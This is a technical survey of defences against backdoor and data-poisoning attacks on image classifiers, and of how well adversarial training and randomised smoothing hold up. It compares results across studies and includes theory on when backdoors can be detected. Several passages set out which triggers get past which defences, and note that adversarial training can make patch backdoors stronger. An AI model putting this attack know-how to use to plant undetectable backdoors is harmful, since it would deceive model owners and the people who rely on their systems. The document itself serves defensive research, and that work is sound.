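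More fine-tuning can remove a simple patch trigger. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 passes and reduced the trigger's success rate to 5% or less in all 11 trials. But fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a related method called NAD together succeeded in only 1 of 69 trials against four other kinds of trigger: a blended picture, a simulated reflection and two patterns hidden in the image's frequencies. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images, then trains the original to match how the copy's internal activity is distributed over the image.

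### Checking each image before classification

A defender who can't find or remove the backdoor can still try to stop the trigger from working. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) places other pictures over each incoming image and classifies the mixtures. The predicted class should vary with the added picture if the image is clean, but remain the target class if the image contains a strong trigger.

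STRIP measures the variation by entropy. If $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of the classifier's answers is 3.3 bits if they are spread evenly over ten classes and zero if they are all the same. An unusually low value suggests a trigger. The method relies on the trigger surviving the added pictures, so it should be less reliable against a faint pattern that they obscure, noise that works only on the image it was made for, or a backdoor that works only on images from one original class.

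Purification can target triggers as well as adversarial noise. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) shrinks each image and enlarges it again with a network trained to restore detail. If the model's answer doesn't change, the method removes one band of frequencies at a time and checks whether the answer changes. If it never does, the method treats the image as clean.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average attack success rate from 99.9% to 7.2% and clean accuracy from 93.3% to 88.2%. Part of the accuracy loss probably comes from using a changed answer as evidence of a trigger, since shrinking can also change the answer for a clean image. SIG's stripes still succeeded 35.6% of the time. On road signs, a visible patch succeeded 54.4% of the time.

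*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) uses heavier processing, blurring the image and then restoring it with an image generator guided by a description of the original's content. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate of five attacks fell to 1.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 89.4% to 86.3%. Clean accuracy fell further on road signs, from 98.1% to 90.8%. Larger images, at 256 by 256 pixels, took about half a second each on a data-centre graphics processor.

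These results depend heavily on trigger size. Both papers tested two earlier purification methods, ZIP and SampDetox, against a patch on CIFAR-10 and got opposite results.

| Patch | Success after ZIP | Success after SampDetox |
|---|---|---|
| Two by two pixels (SemPurify's test) | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Six by six pixels (Lite-BD's test) | 100% | 98.8% |

This may be because blurring fades small patches more than large ones. If a blur replaces each pixel with the average of the five by five block around it, a white patch of two by two pixels on black fades to at most 4/25, or 16%, of its original brightness. A six by six patch stays fully white at its centre, and Miah and Bi suggest that the generator then reconstructs it. SemPurify also starts with a blur, and its CIFAR-10 patches were only two by two pixels, so its low attack success rates may not hold for larger patches.

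### Larger datasets and newer attacks

Most defences appear effective in the papers that introduce them. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how 183 papers tested backdoor defences. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knew the defence. Most tests used mislabelled poison and visible triggers, and SIG was the newest of the five most common attacks.

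The same team then ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks, four network designs and three datasets. On MNIST, the best defences worked well against patch, blended-picture and warp triggers. NAD and PDB, which works during training, reduced attack success to about 10–18% and kept clean accuracy between about 92% and 99%.

Results on CIFAR-100 varied more between attacks. NAD and PDB could reduce the success rate of simple patches and added patterns to 1% or less, with clean accuracy of 60–70%. Narcissus, which uses a faint trigger and correctly labelled images, was much harder to stop. The defences that reduced its success rate most also reduced clean accuracy to below 10%. Another defence left clean accuracy at 53%, but Narcissus still succeeded about 22% of the time.

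The table shows CIFAR-100 results for four defences that someone with only a finished model could use. The figures are averages over attacks and network designs.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned model | Attack success, 1% poisoned | Attack success, 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD (fine-tuning with a repaired copy) | 68.3% | 33.2% | 25.0% |
| I-BAU (unlearning patterns that fool the model) | 39.6% | 24.6% | 26.2% |
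| Scale-Up (screening brightened copies of each image) | 62.4% | 62.4% | 84.3% |
| BadExpert (screening each image) | 82.4% | 73.9% | 98.7% |

On ImageNet, only Metasift kept attack success below 1% while maintaining useful accuracy on clean images, about 71%. Almost every other defence either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's accuracy. Metasift selects clean data before training, so it can't help someone who has only downloaded a model.

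Similarly, the backdoor detectors tested, including Neural Cleanse, generally found BadNets' patch but missed successful Narcissus attacks.

Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and acknowledge that tuning might have improved some results. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't easily tune a defence against it. Across ten runs of one patch attack, the attack's success rate after defence varied widely for more than half of the defences.

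### What repair costs a clean model

Most people who apply a defence to a downloaded model won't know whether the model has a backdoor, so the effect on clean models matters. BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, measures the harm a defence does by how much it lowers a poisoned model's clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues compared this with the effect on a "twin" model trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images out of 50,000. They used a twin only if the trigger worked on it less than 5% of the time.

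The table gives both losses for a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, in percentage points. A negative loss is a gain.

| Defence | Loss in the poisoned model | Loss in the clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse, with repair | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP (removing sensitive neurons) | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU (unlearning shared adversarial examples) | 1.39 | 2.70 |
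| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 9.4 | 33.2 |

Anti-backdoor learning ruined the twin model, probably because there were almost no poisoned images to isolate and it unlearned ordinary ones instead. Fine-pruning did not seem to reduce the poisoned model's accuracy, but it lowered the twin's by about one percentage point.

Xu and colleagues also found that a training setting had distorted some published figures for the accuracy a model loses when it is repaired. Training usually takes smaller steps towards the end, which lets the weights settle and raises accuracy. For WaNet and two other attacks, BackdoorBench copied schedules designed for 600 to 1,000 passes through the training data, which first reduce the step size after pass 100. The benchmark stops at pass 100, so the reduction never happens. A defence that fine-tunes such a model also finishes its training, and the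 resulting gain in accuracy can hide the loss caused by the repair.

They checked this by swapping the schedules of WaNet and BadNets. The next table shows the twins' accuracy before repair and the average change from fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD. Adding the two gives the accuracy after repair.

| Twin | Step size | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never falls (as published) | 91.50% | +1.84 | 93.34% |
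| WaNet | Falls gradually | 94.18% | −0.78 | 93.40% |
| BadNets | Falls gradually (as published) | 93.71% | −0.50 | 93.21% |
| BadNets | Never falls | 91.09% | +2.08 | 93.17% |

All four end with accuracies within a quarter of a point of each other, so whether repair appears to raise or lower accuracy depends on the starting accuracy. The benchmark's overall rating counts any gain as zero loss. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that proposed defences and cited the benchmark, and found two whose claims of no lost accuracy depended on these under-trained models. The error doesn't affect comparisons between defences against the same attack, because those defences all start from the same model.

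Average accuracy can also hide damage to particular classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired CIFAR-100 model with an attack success rate of 0.05% and an overall accuracy 0.72 points higher than before, but its worst-affected class had lost 24 to 26 points. With 100 equally common classes, a loss of 25 points in one class lowers the average by a quarter of a point, and gains elsewhere can easily cancel it.

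### Backdoors that return

A low attack success rate after repair doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. Suppose a repair lowers the marker's weight in the toy classifier from 7 to 4. A stamped image of class A then scores −1, so the trigger no longer works. But if the attacker can poison later training at the original rate of 1%, the weight will pass 5 again after about 160 steps, compared with about 600 from zero. The attacker may not need retraining, because doubling the marker's strength raises the score to 3.

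Song and colleagues cite two studies with similar findings in real networks. Min and colleagues showed that backdoors could recover rapidly in models whose attack success rates were very low after repair. Zhu and colleagues showed that backdoors could stay dormant after several existing defences and later reactivate. Testing a repaired model with the original trigger at its original strength can therefore miss what remains of the backdoor.

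*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor in pretrained image networks that becomes active when someone fine-tunes them. Testing the downloaded network might therefore miss a backdoor that will be active in the finished classifier.

### What theory allows

Cryptographic backdoors can make a tampered model indistinguishable from an honest one, at least for some kinds of model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore ask an easier question: given a model and one particular input, can a defender tell whether that input activates a backdoor? They define a game for classifiers with two classes:

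1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest classifier $f$.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger $x^*$, which is one complete input rather than a pattern added to many.
3. The attacker builds a classifier $f^*$ that gives a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ and differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

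The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could swap the roles of the honest and backdoored classifiers, and the defender could not tell which was which.

A defender with unlimited computing time can check whether an input is a trigger by labelling random inputs with the suspicious model's answers and using them to predict the model's answer on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the model, the input is probably a trigger. This works because a small sample is unlikely to include any input on which the backdoored model differs from the honest one.

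Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, the measure of flexibility that also appears in Manoj and Blum's theorem. The defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. With samples of about 200,000 inputs, the proof limits the defender's failure rate to about 1.5%. If $d$ were a million, $d\varepsilon$ would be 1 and the defender might do no better than guessing. Deep networks are very flexible, so a guarantee of this kind would cover only extremely rare triggers.

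The general method also takes exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues prove that a faster version exists for any family that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Sometimes detection is even easier than learning. For example, a decision tree classifies an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about it. Changing the answer for very few inputs requires a long series of questions, so the defender can check for a backdoor by counting them. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, at most about one random input in 1,000 needs 20 questions or more.

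Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble a small logic circuit so that no efficient defender can detect a backdoor in it noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the trigger. A large enough neural network can imitate such a circuit, so no efficient check can work for every network an attacker might build. This result doesn't cover networks trained in the ordinary way on poisoned images, which may be much easier to check.

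## Whether a defence against one attack works against the other

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same label to an image and to every slightly altered version of it. It should therefore stop the model from relying on a trigger fainter than those alterations. A large patch used as a trigger should still work, because the alterations are too slight to hide it.

The toy classifier makes this prediction more exact. Suppose a trigger raises some pixel values by $a$ steps, the training budget is $\varepsilon$ steps, and a share $p$ of the training images have the trigger and the target label. The noise that adversarial training calculates weakens the trigger in each poisoned image to $a-\varepsilon$. It also shifts the same pixels by $\varepsilon$ in clean images, which keep their correct labels and so teach the model to ignore the pattern. If every image pushed equally hard on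 the trigger's weights, the upward and downward pushes would be in proportion to

$$p\,(a-\varepsilon) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-p)\,\varepsilon$$

With a budget of 8 and 5% of the images poisoned, a trigger of 20 steps gets an upward push of 0.6 and a downward push of 7.6, so the model shouldn't learn it. A white patch on a black corner changes values by 255 steps. Its upward push is 12.4 against the same downward push, so the model should learn it. In practice, clean images push downward less once the model fits them well, which favours the attacker.

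Adversarial training may even help a patch whose poisoned images have correct labels. Training on such an image normally pushes the marker's weight with a strength of only 0.007, because the image's content already gives a score of +5. If the training noise lowers that score to 1, the strength rises to 0.27, about 40 times as much. Turner and colleagues added adversarial noise to their poisoned images for this reason, but adversarial training adds it to every image, so the attacker doesn't have to.

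### Patches that become easier to learn

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found this effect in real networks. They put small stickers on correctly labelled images of the target class, at a poisoning rate of 5%, and compared ordinary training with adversarial training.

| Dataset | Training budget | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training |
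|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 of the full range | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 3.9% | 65.4% |

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the backdoor attack's success rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. Training that provides a mathematical guarantee against faint noise also made the backdoor stronger. With 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, one such method raised the attack's success rate from 81.8% to 100%.

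Weng and colleagues explain that a robust network relies on features that small changes can't erase, and a sticker is such a feature. This doesn't fully account for one of their own results. When a trigger only removed the blue from a small region, which they regard as non-robust, its success rate on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 33.5% to 72.4%. In the meta-review published with the paper, NeurIPS (2020) questioned whether "trade-off" was the best description and preferred the narrower claim that robust models rely on different features and so more readily pick up triggers that are consistent with the class.

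### Why other experiments found the opposite

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied both the trigger and the perturbation budget used in adversarial training. When the trigger was a small checkerboard patch on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, attack success rose with the budget and was still 100% at 12/255. It fell to nearly zero at 16/255, but accuracy on clean images was only about 70% at that budget.

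A trigger made by faintly blending a picture into the image was much easier to stop. Calculated noise with a budget of 4/255 reduced the attack's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%, with a clean accuracy of 87.2%. Random noise that lowered clean accuracy by about as much left the attack succeeding 56.9% of the time, so most of the reduction came from calculating the noise.

Manoj and Blum added a faint X as a trigger to wrongly labelled MNIST digits. The X changed pixels by at most 0.3 of the brightness range, the same limit they used for the changes in adversarial training. After ordinary training, the trigger always worked once 5% of the data was poisoned. After adversarial training, it worked at most 1% of the time at poisoning rates up to 20%, and 5% of the time at 30%.

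The poison also raised the training error. Without poison, the adversarially trained network misclassified 9% of its training digits under attack. With 20% of the digits poisoned, the error was 27%, which is what would result if the network failed to learn the poisoned digits and still misclassified 9% of the rest ($0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.09 \approx 27\%$). An owner who expects a low error could therefore take a high one as evidence of tampering. This would be harder on CIFAR-10, where adversarially trained networks make many errors even without poison.

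A later study, *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024), supports the distinction between patches and faint triggers. It used wrong labels and a higher poisoning rate. The next table summarizes the main results.

| Study | Trigger | Labels | Poisoning rate | Training budget | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Sticker, CIFAR-10 | Correct | 5% | 8/255 | 99.9% |
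| Weng and colleagues | Sticker, CIFAR-10 | Correct | 5% | 16/255 | 100% |
| Gao and colleagues | Checkerboard patch, CIFAR-10 | Correct | 0.5% | 12/255 | 100% |
| Gao and colleagues | Checkerboard patch, CIFAR-10 | Correct | 0.5% | 16/255 | Nearly 0% |
| Gao and colleagues | Blended picture, CIFAR-10 | Wrong | 5% | 4/255 | 4.6% |
| Manoj and Blum | Faint X, MNIST | Wrong | 5% | 0.3 of the full range | 0% |
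| Zhao and Wressnegger | BadNets patch, CIFAR-10 | Wrong | 10% | 8/255 | 100% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | Blended picture, CIFAR-10 | Wrong | 10% | 8/255 | 3.4% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | WaNet's warp, CIFAR-10 | Wrong | 10% | 8/255 | 3.6% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of trigger. Weng's group tested mainly visible stickers, while Manoj and Blum used a trigger that the training noise could completely erase. That is why two experiments on MNIST with the same budget had opposite results.

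The two results at 16/255 still conflict, most likely because the poisoning rates differed. Weng's group poisoned ten times as many images. By the toy formula, the upward push on a full-contrast patch is 12.0 at a poisoning rate of 5% but only 1.2 at 0.5%, against a downward push of about 15 to 16. Zhao and Wressnegger also found that adversarial training stops patches better when fewer images are poisoned. But the two experiments also used different networks and patches, and none of these studies varied the poisoning rate alone at that budget.

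Adversarial training can stop some triggers that exceed its budget. The blended pictures changed some pixel values by up to about 25 steps, well beyond budgets of 4 or 8. The toy formula allows for this, because clean images with correct labels outnumber the poisoned ones.

### Training against moved pixels

Slight changes in brightness do little to erase a patch, but moving its pixels easily distorts it. Gao's group therefore tried *spatial adversarial training*, which shifts pixels slightly in the directions that raise the loss. This cut the patch's success rate from 100% to 3.0%, with 84.2% accuracy on clean images. The blended picture still worked about 80% of the time.

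A classifier's owner doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues developed *composite adversarial training*, which combines moved pixels with faint noise. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, attack success fell to 5.5%, but clean accuracy dropped by almost 20 points. In a 2023 journal version, they found that the combination no longer fully stopped patch triggers at poisoning rates of 5% or 10%.

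They also tried to design poison that would survive adversarial training, using the gradient matching behind Sleeper Agent. It succeeded up to 48.7% of the time against ordinary training but less than 3% of the time against adversarial training at 8/255. This is weak evidence of safety, since they suspect the optimisation was too hard to solve. An attacker wouldn't need such poison anyway, because an ordinary visible patch already works against adversarial training. A harder test would design the poison to defeat the composite method.

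### Noise in every training image

Adversarial training has a clearer justification against unlearnable noise. Suppose someone has changed a training image $x$ to $x'$, moving no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. The original image is then among the changed versions of $x'$ that adversarial training considers, so

$$L(\theta,x,y)\ \leq\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon} L(\theta,x'+\delta,y)$$

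A model with a low adversarial loss on the altered images therefore also has a low loss on the originals. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) proposes adversarial training as a defence against this kind of training noise, and it restores much of the lost accuracy. It usually can't restore all of it, because the adversarial loss on photographs stays fairly high, and the inequality then allows the loss on the originals to be high too.

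The inequality also shows that someone protecting photographs can defeat the defence by using more noise than the trainer's budget, or a change the budget doesn't cover, such as a colour shift. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) examines how noise within the budget may still damage robustness. A test image with adversarial noise of size $\varepsilon$ can be $2\varepsilon$ away from the altered training image. For the argument to cover such images, a trainer who wanted robustness at 8/255 would have to train at 16/255, the budget at which Gao's network had a clean accuracy of about 70%.

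### Smoothing the training data

If the owner applies randomised smoothing only to test images, it guarantees that a correctly classified clean image will keep its label after a trigger is added, but only if the trigger's Euclidean length is less than the certified radius. Few triggers are that short. A white patch of three by three pixels on black has a length of 5.2, while the certified radius in the earlier smoothing example was only 0.58.

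For a longer trigger, the guarantee can help the attacker. The owner receives only the triggered image, and a strong backdoor makes the model give noisy copies of that image the same wrong label. Smoothing then certifies that label as stable. It also can't detect whether poisoning has changed the model's predictions on clean images.

To get a guarantee against poisoning, the owner has to treat the whole training set as the input. The owner adds random noise to every training image, trains a model, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and lets the models vote. Weber and colleagues proposed a provable defence against backdoors of this kind, called RAB, in 2020. If an attacker changes $r$ training images by a length $t$ each, the training set moves by a total distance of $t\sqrt r$. The vote on a given test image can't change if

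$$t\sqrt r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $p$ is a lower bound on the share of models that give the winning answer.

For the checkerboard attack with 20 poisoned images, each change of 10/255 per value has a length of 2.17, so their combined length is 9.7. Even with $p = 0.99$, the owner would need noise with a standard deviation of 4.2, more than four times the range from black to white. No model could learn much from such images. The guarantee is therefore practical only for very few or very faint changes, and it can't cover unlearnable noise, which alters every image. Pixel noise doesn't protect against wrong labels, so the owner would also have to randomise the labels.

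As with voting over separate parts of the data, adversarial noise can still fool the vote unless the owner smooths the test images as well.

### Backdoor defences against adversarial noise

Removing poisoned images can't by itself make a model robust to adversarial noise, because a model trained on clean images isn't robust to it. In Manoj and Blum's experiment, an ordinary network trained on unpoisoned MNIST misclassified 1% of test digits without adversarial noise and all of them with it.

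Manoj and Blum also prove that, under certain assumptions, filtering out backdoors and learning a robust classifier are nearly equivalent problems. The equivalence assumes that the owner uses adversarial training on the images left after filtering, so it doesn't contradict their experiment.

Even a perfect repair by pruning or trigger search would only restore the model that clean training would have produced, which would still be vulnerable to faint adversarial noise. Repairing a model with a recovered trigger teaches it to ignore that pattern, but an attacker can calculate new noise for each image. Some repair methods unlearn many adversarial patterns instead of one trigger and might protect better against such noise.

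Adversarial training can also affect how well backdoor defences work. Weng's group tested spectral signatures and activation clustering on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and both did about as well as removing images from the target class at random. When half of the class was poisoned, 50.1% of the images removed by spectral signatures and 48.2% of those removed by activation clustering were poisoned. When a tenth was poisoned, the figures were 10.6% and 9.6%.

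Neural Cleanse seemed to work better on adversarially trained networks. After repair, a complex watermark trigger still worked 39.3% of the time on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, but only 1.2% of the time on an adversarially trained one. In both comparisons, however, the ordinary networks were trained on poisoned images with wrong labels and the adversarially trained ones on poisoned images with correct labels, so the labels could explain part of either difference. Correct labels alone are known to make poisoned images harder to filter out.

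Natural backdoors also seem to become rarer in robust models, but not steadily. Tao and colleagues searched for them in adversarially trained ImageNet models. The triggers' success rate fell to 20% in a model trained with a Euclidean budget of 1, but they found a trigger that worked 60% of the time in a model trained with a budget of 3.

### Methods aimed at both attacks

Zhao and Wressnegger, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, designed a method called *A-ABL* around the fact that adversarial training stops faint triggers but not patches. It has three stages:

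1. Train an ordinary network on all the images for 20 passes.
2. Try to change the network's answer on each training image with noise of 2/255, and discard the images that resist.
3. Train a new network on the remaining images with adversarial training at 8/255.

Discarding the images whose labels are hardest to change with faint noise can remove those with a backdoor trigger. Such noise easily changes the label of most clean images, but a trigger patch makes the classifier favour the target class too strongly for the noise to have that effect. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes an earlier defence based on the same observation, that an adversarial attack needs many more steps to change the label of an image with a trigger.

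On CIFAR-10, the second stage reduced the share of BadNets images from 10% to 0.13% but removed almost none of the blended images. Neither stage is enough on its own. For one attack whose trigger varies between images, only about 130 of the remaining images (0.32%) were poisoned, yet ordinary training on the remaining set still produced a backdoor that worked 99.9% of the time. Adversarial training reduced this to 6.9%.

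Across seven attacks, the full method reduced average attack success to 3.0%, compared with 59.2% for adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy was 82.9% and robust accuracy 47.2%, about the same as for adversarial training alone. The full method did worse when 20% of the images were poisoned with WaNet, which still succeeded 14.3% of the time.

Zhao and Wressnegger measure robust accuracy with ten-step PGD, so AutoAttack would probably give a lower figure. They also report no attack designed to defeat A-ABL. An attacker might look for a trigger weak enough to pass the second stage but strong enough to survive the third.

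Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, repair a model that has already been trained. They found that when they attacked a backdoored model without aiming for a particular class, the model assigned most of the adversarial examples to the backdoor's target class. The examples also produced internal features similar to those of triggered images. Fine-tuning on these examples with their correct labels should therefore work much like fine-tuning on correctly labelled images containing the real trigger, which the model's owner doesn't have.

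Their full method also filters the images used for the repair, so not all of them have to be clean. It reduced the success rates of five attacks on CIFAR-10 from about 99% or more to between 0.3% and 1.4%, with clean accuracy between 92% and 94%. Niu and colleagues also report competitive resistance to adversarial noise. But similar networks that Zhao and Wressnegger trained at 8/255 reached only about 83% clean accuracy, so the repaired models probably don't resist as much noise.

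The explanation may not hold for every backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), the same kind of attack fooled a backdoored model on most images but didn't favour the target class. The backdoor remained, but it wasn't close to most images. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples would be less likely to remove such a backdoor, and an owner couldn't take an even spread of wrong answers as a sign that the model is clean.

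The table combines these results with those for the other defences. "Untested" means that none of these studies measured the effect. Few of the backdoor tests included an attacker who knew the defence.

| Defence | Adversarial noise | Patch trigger | Faint whole-image trigger | Unlearnable noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Partly works | Usually does not work, and can help the attacker | Works if the budget is large enough | Partly works |
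| Composite adversarial training | Untested | Works at low poisoning rates | Mostly works | Untested |
| Smoothing test images | Works within the certified radius | Does not work | Partly works, for very short triggers | Does not work |
| Smoothing training images | Does not work alone | Partly works, for very small total changes | Partly works, for very small total changes | Does not work |
| Filtering the training data | Does not work | Works on most wrongly labelled poison | Partly works | Untested |
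| Voting over separate models | Does not work | Partly works, for few poisoned images | Partly works, for few poisoned images | Untested |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | Untested, but unlikely to work | Partly works | Usually does not work | Untested |
| Trigger search and repair | Untested, but unlikely to work | Works on small patches | Usually does not work | Untested |
| Purification | Partly works, but weak against adaptive attacks | Partly works | Partly works | Partly works |
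| A-ABL | Partly works | Works | Works | Untested |
| Fine-tuning on adversarial examples | Partly works | Works | Works | Untested |
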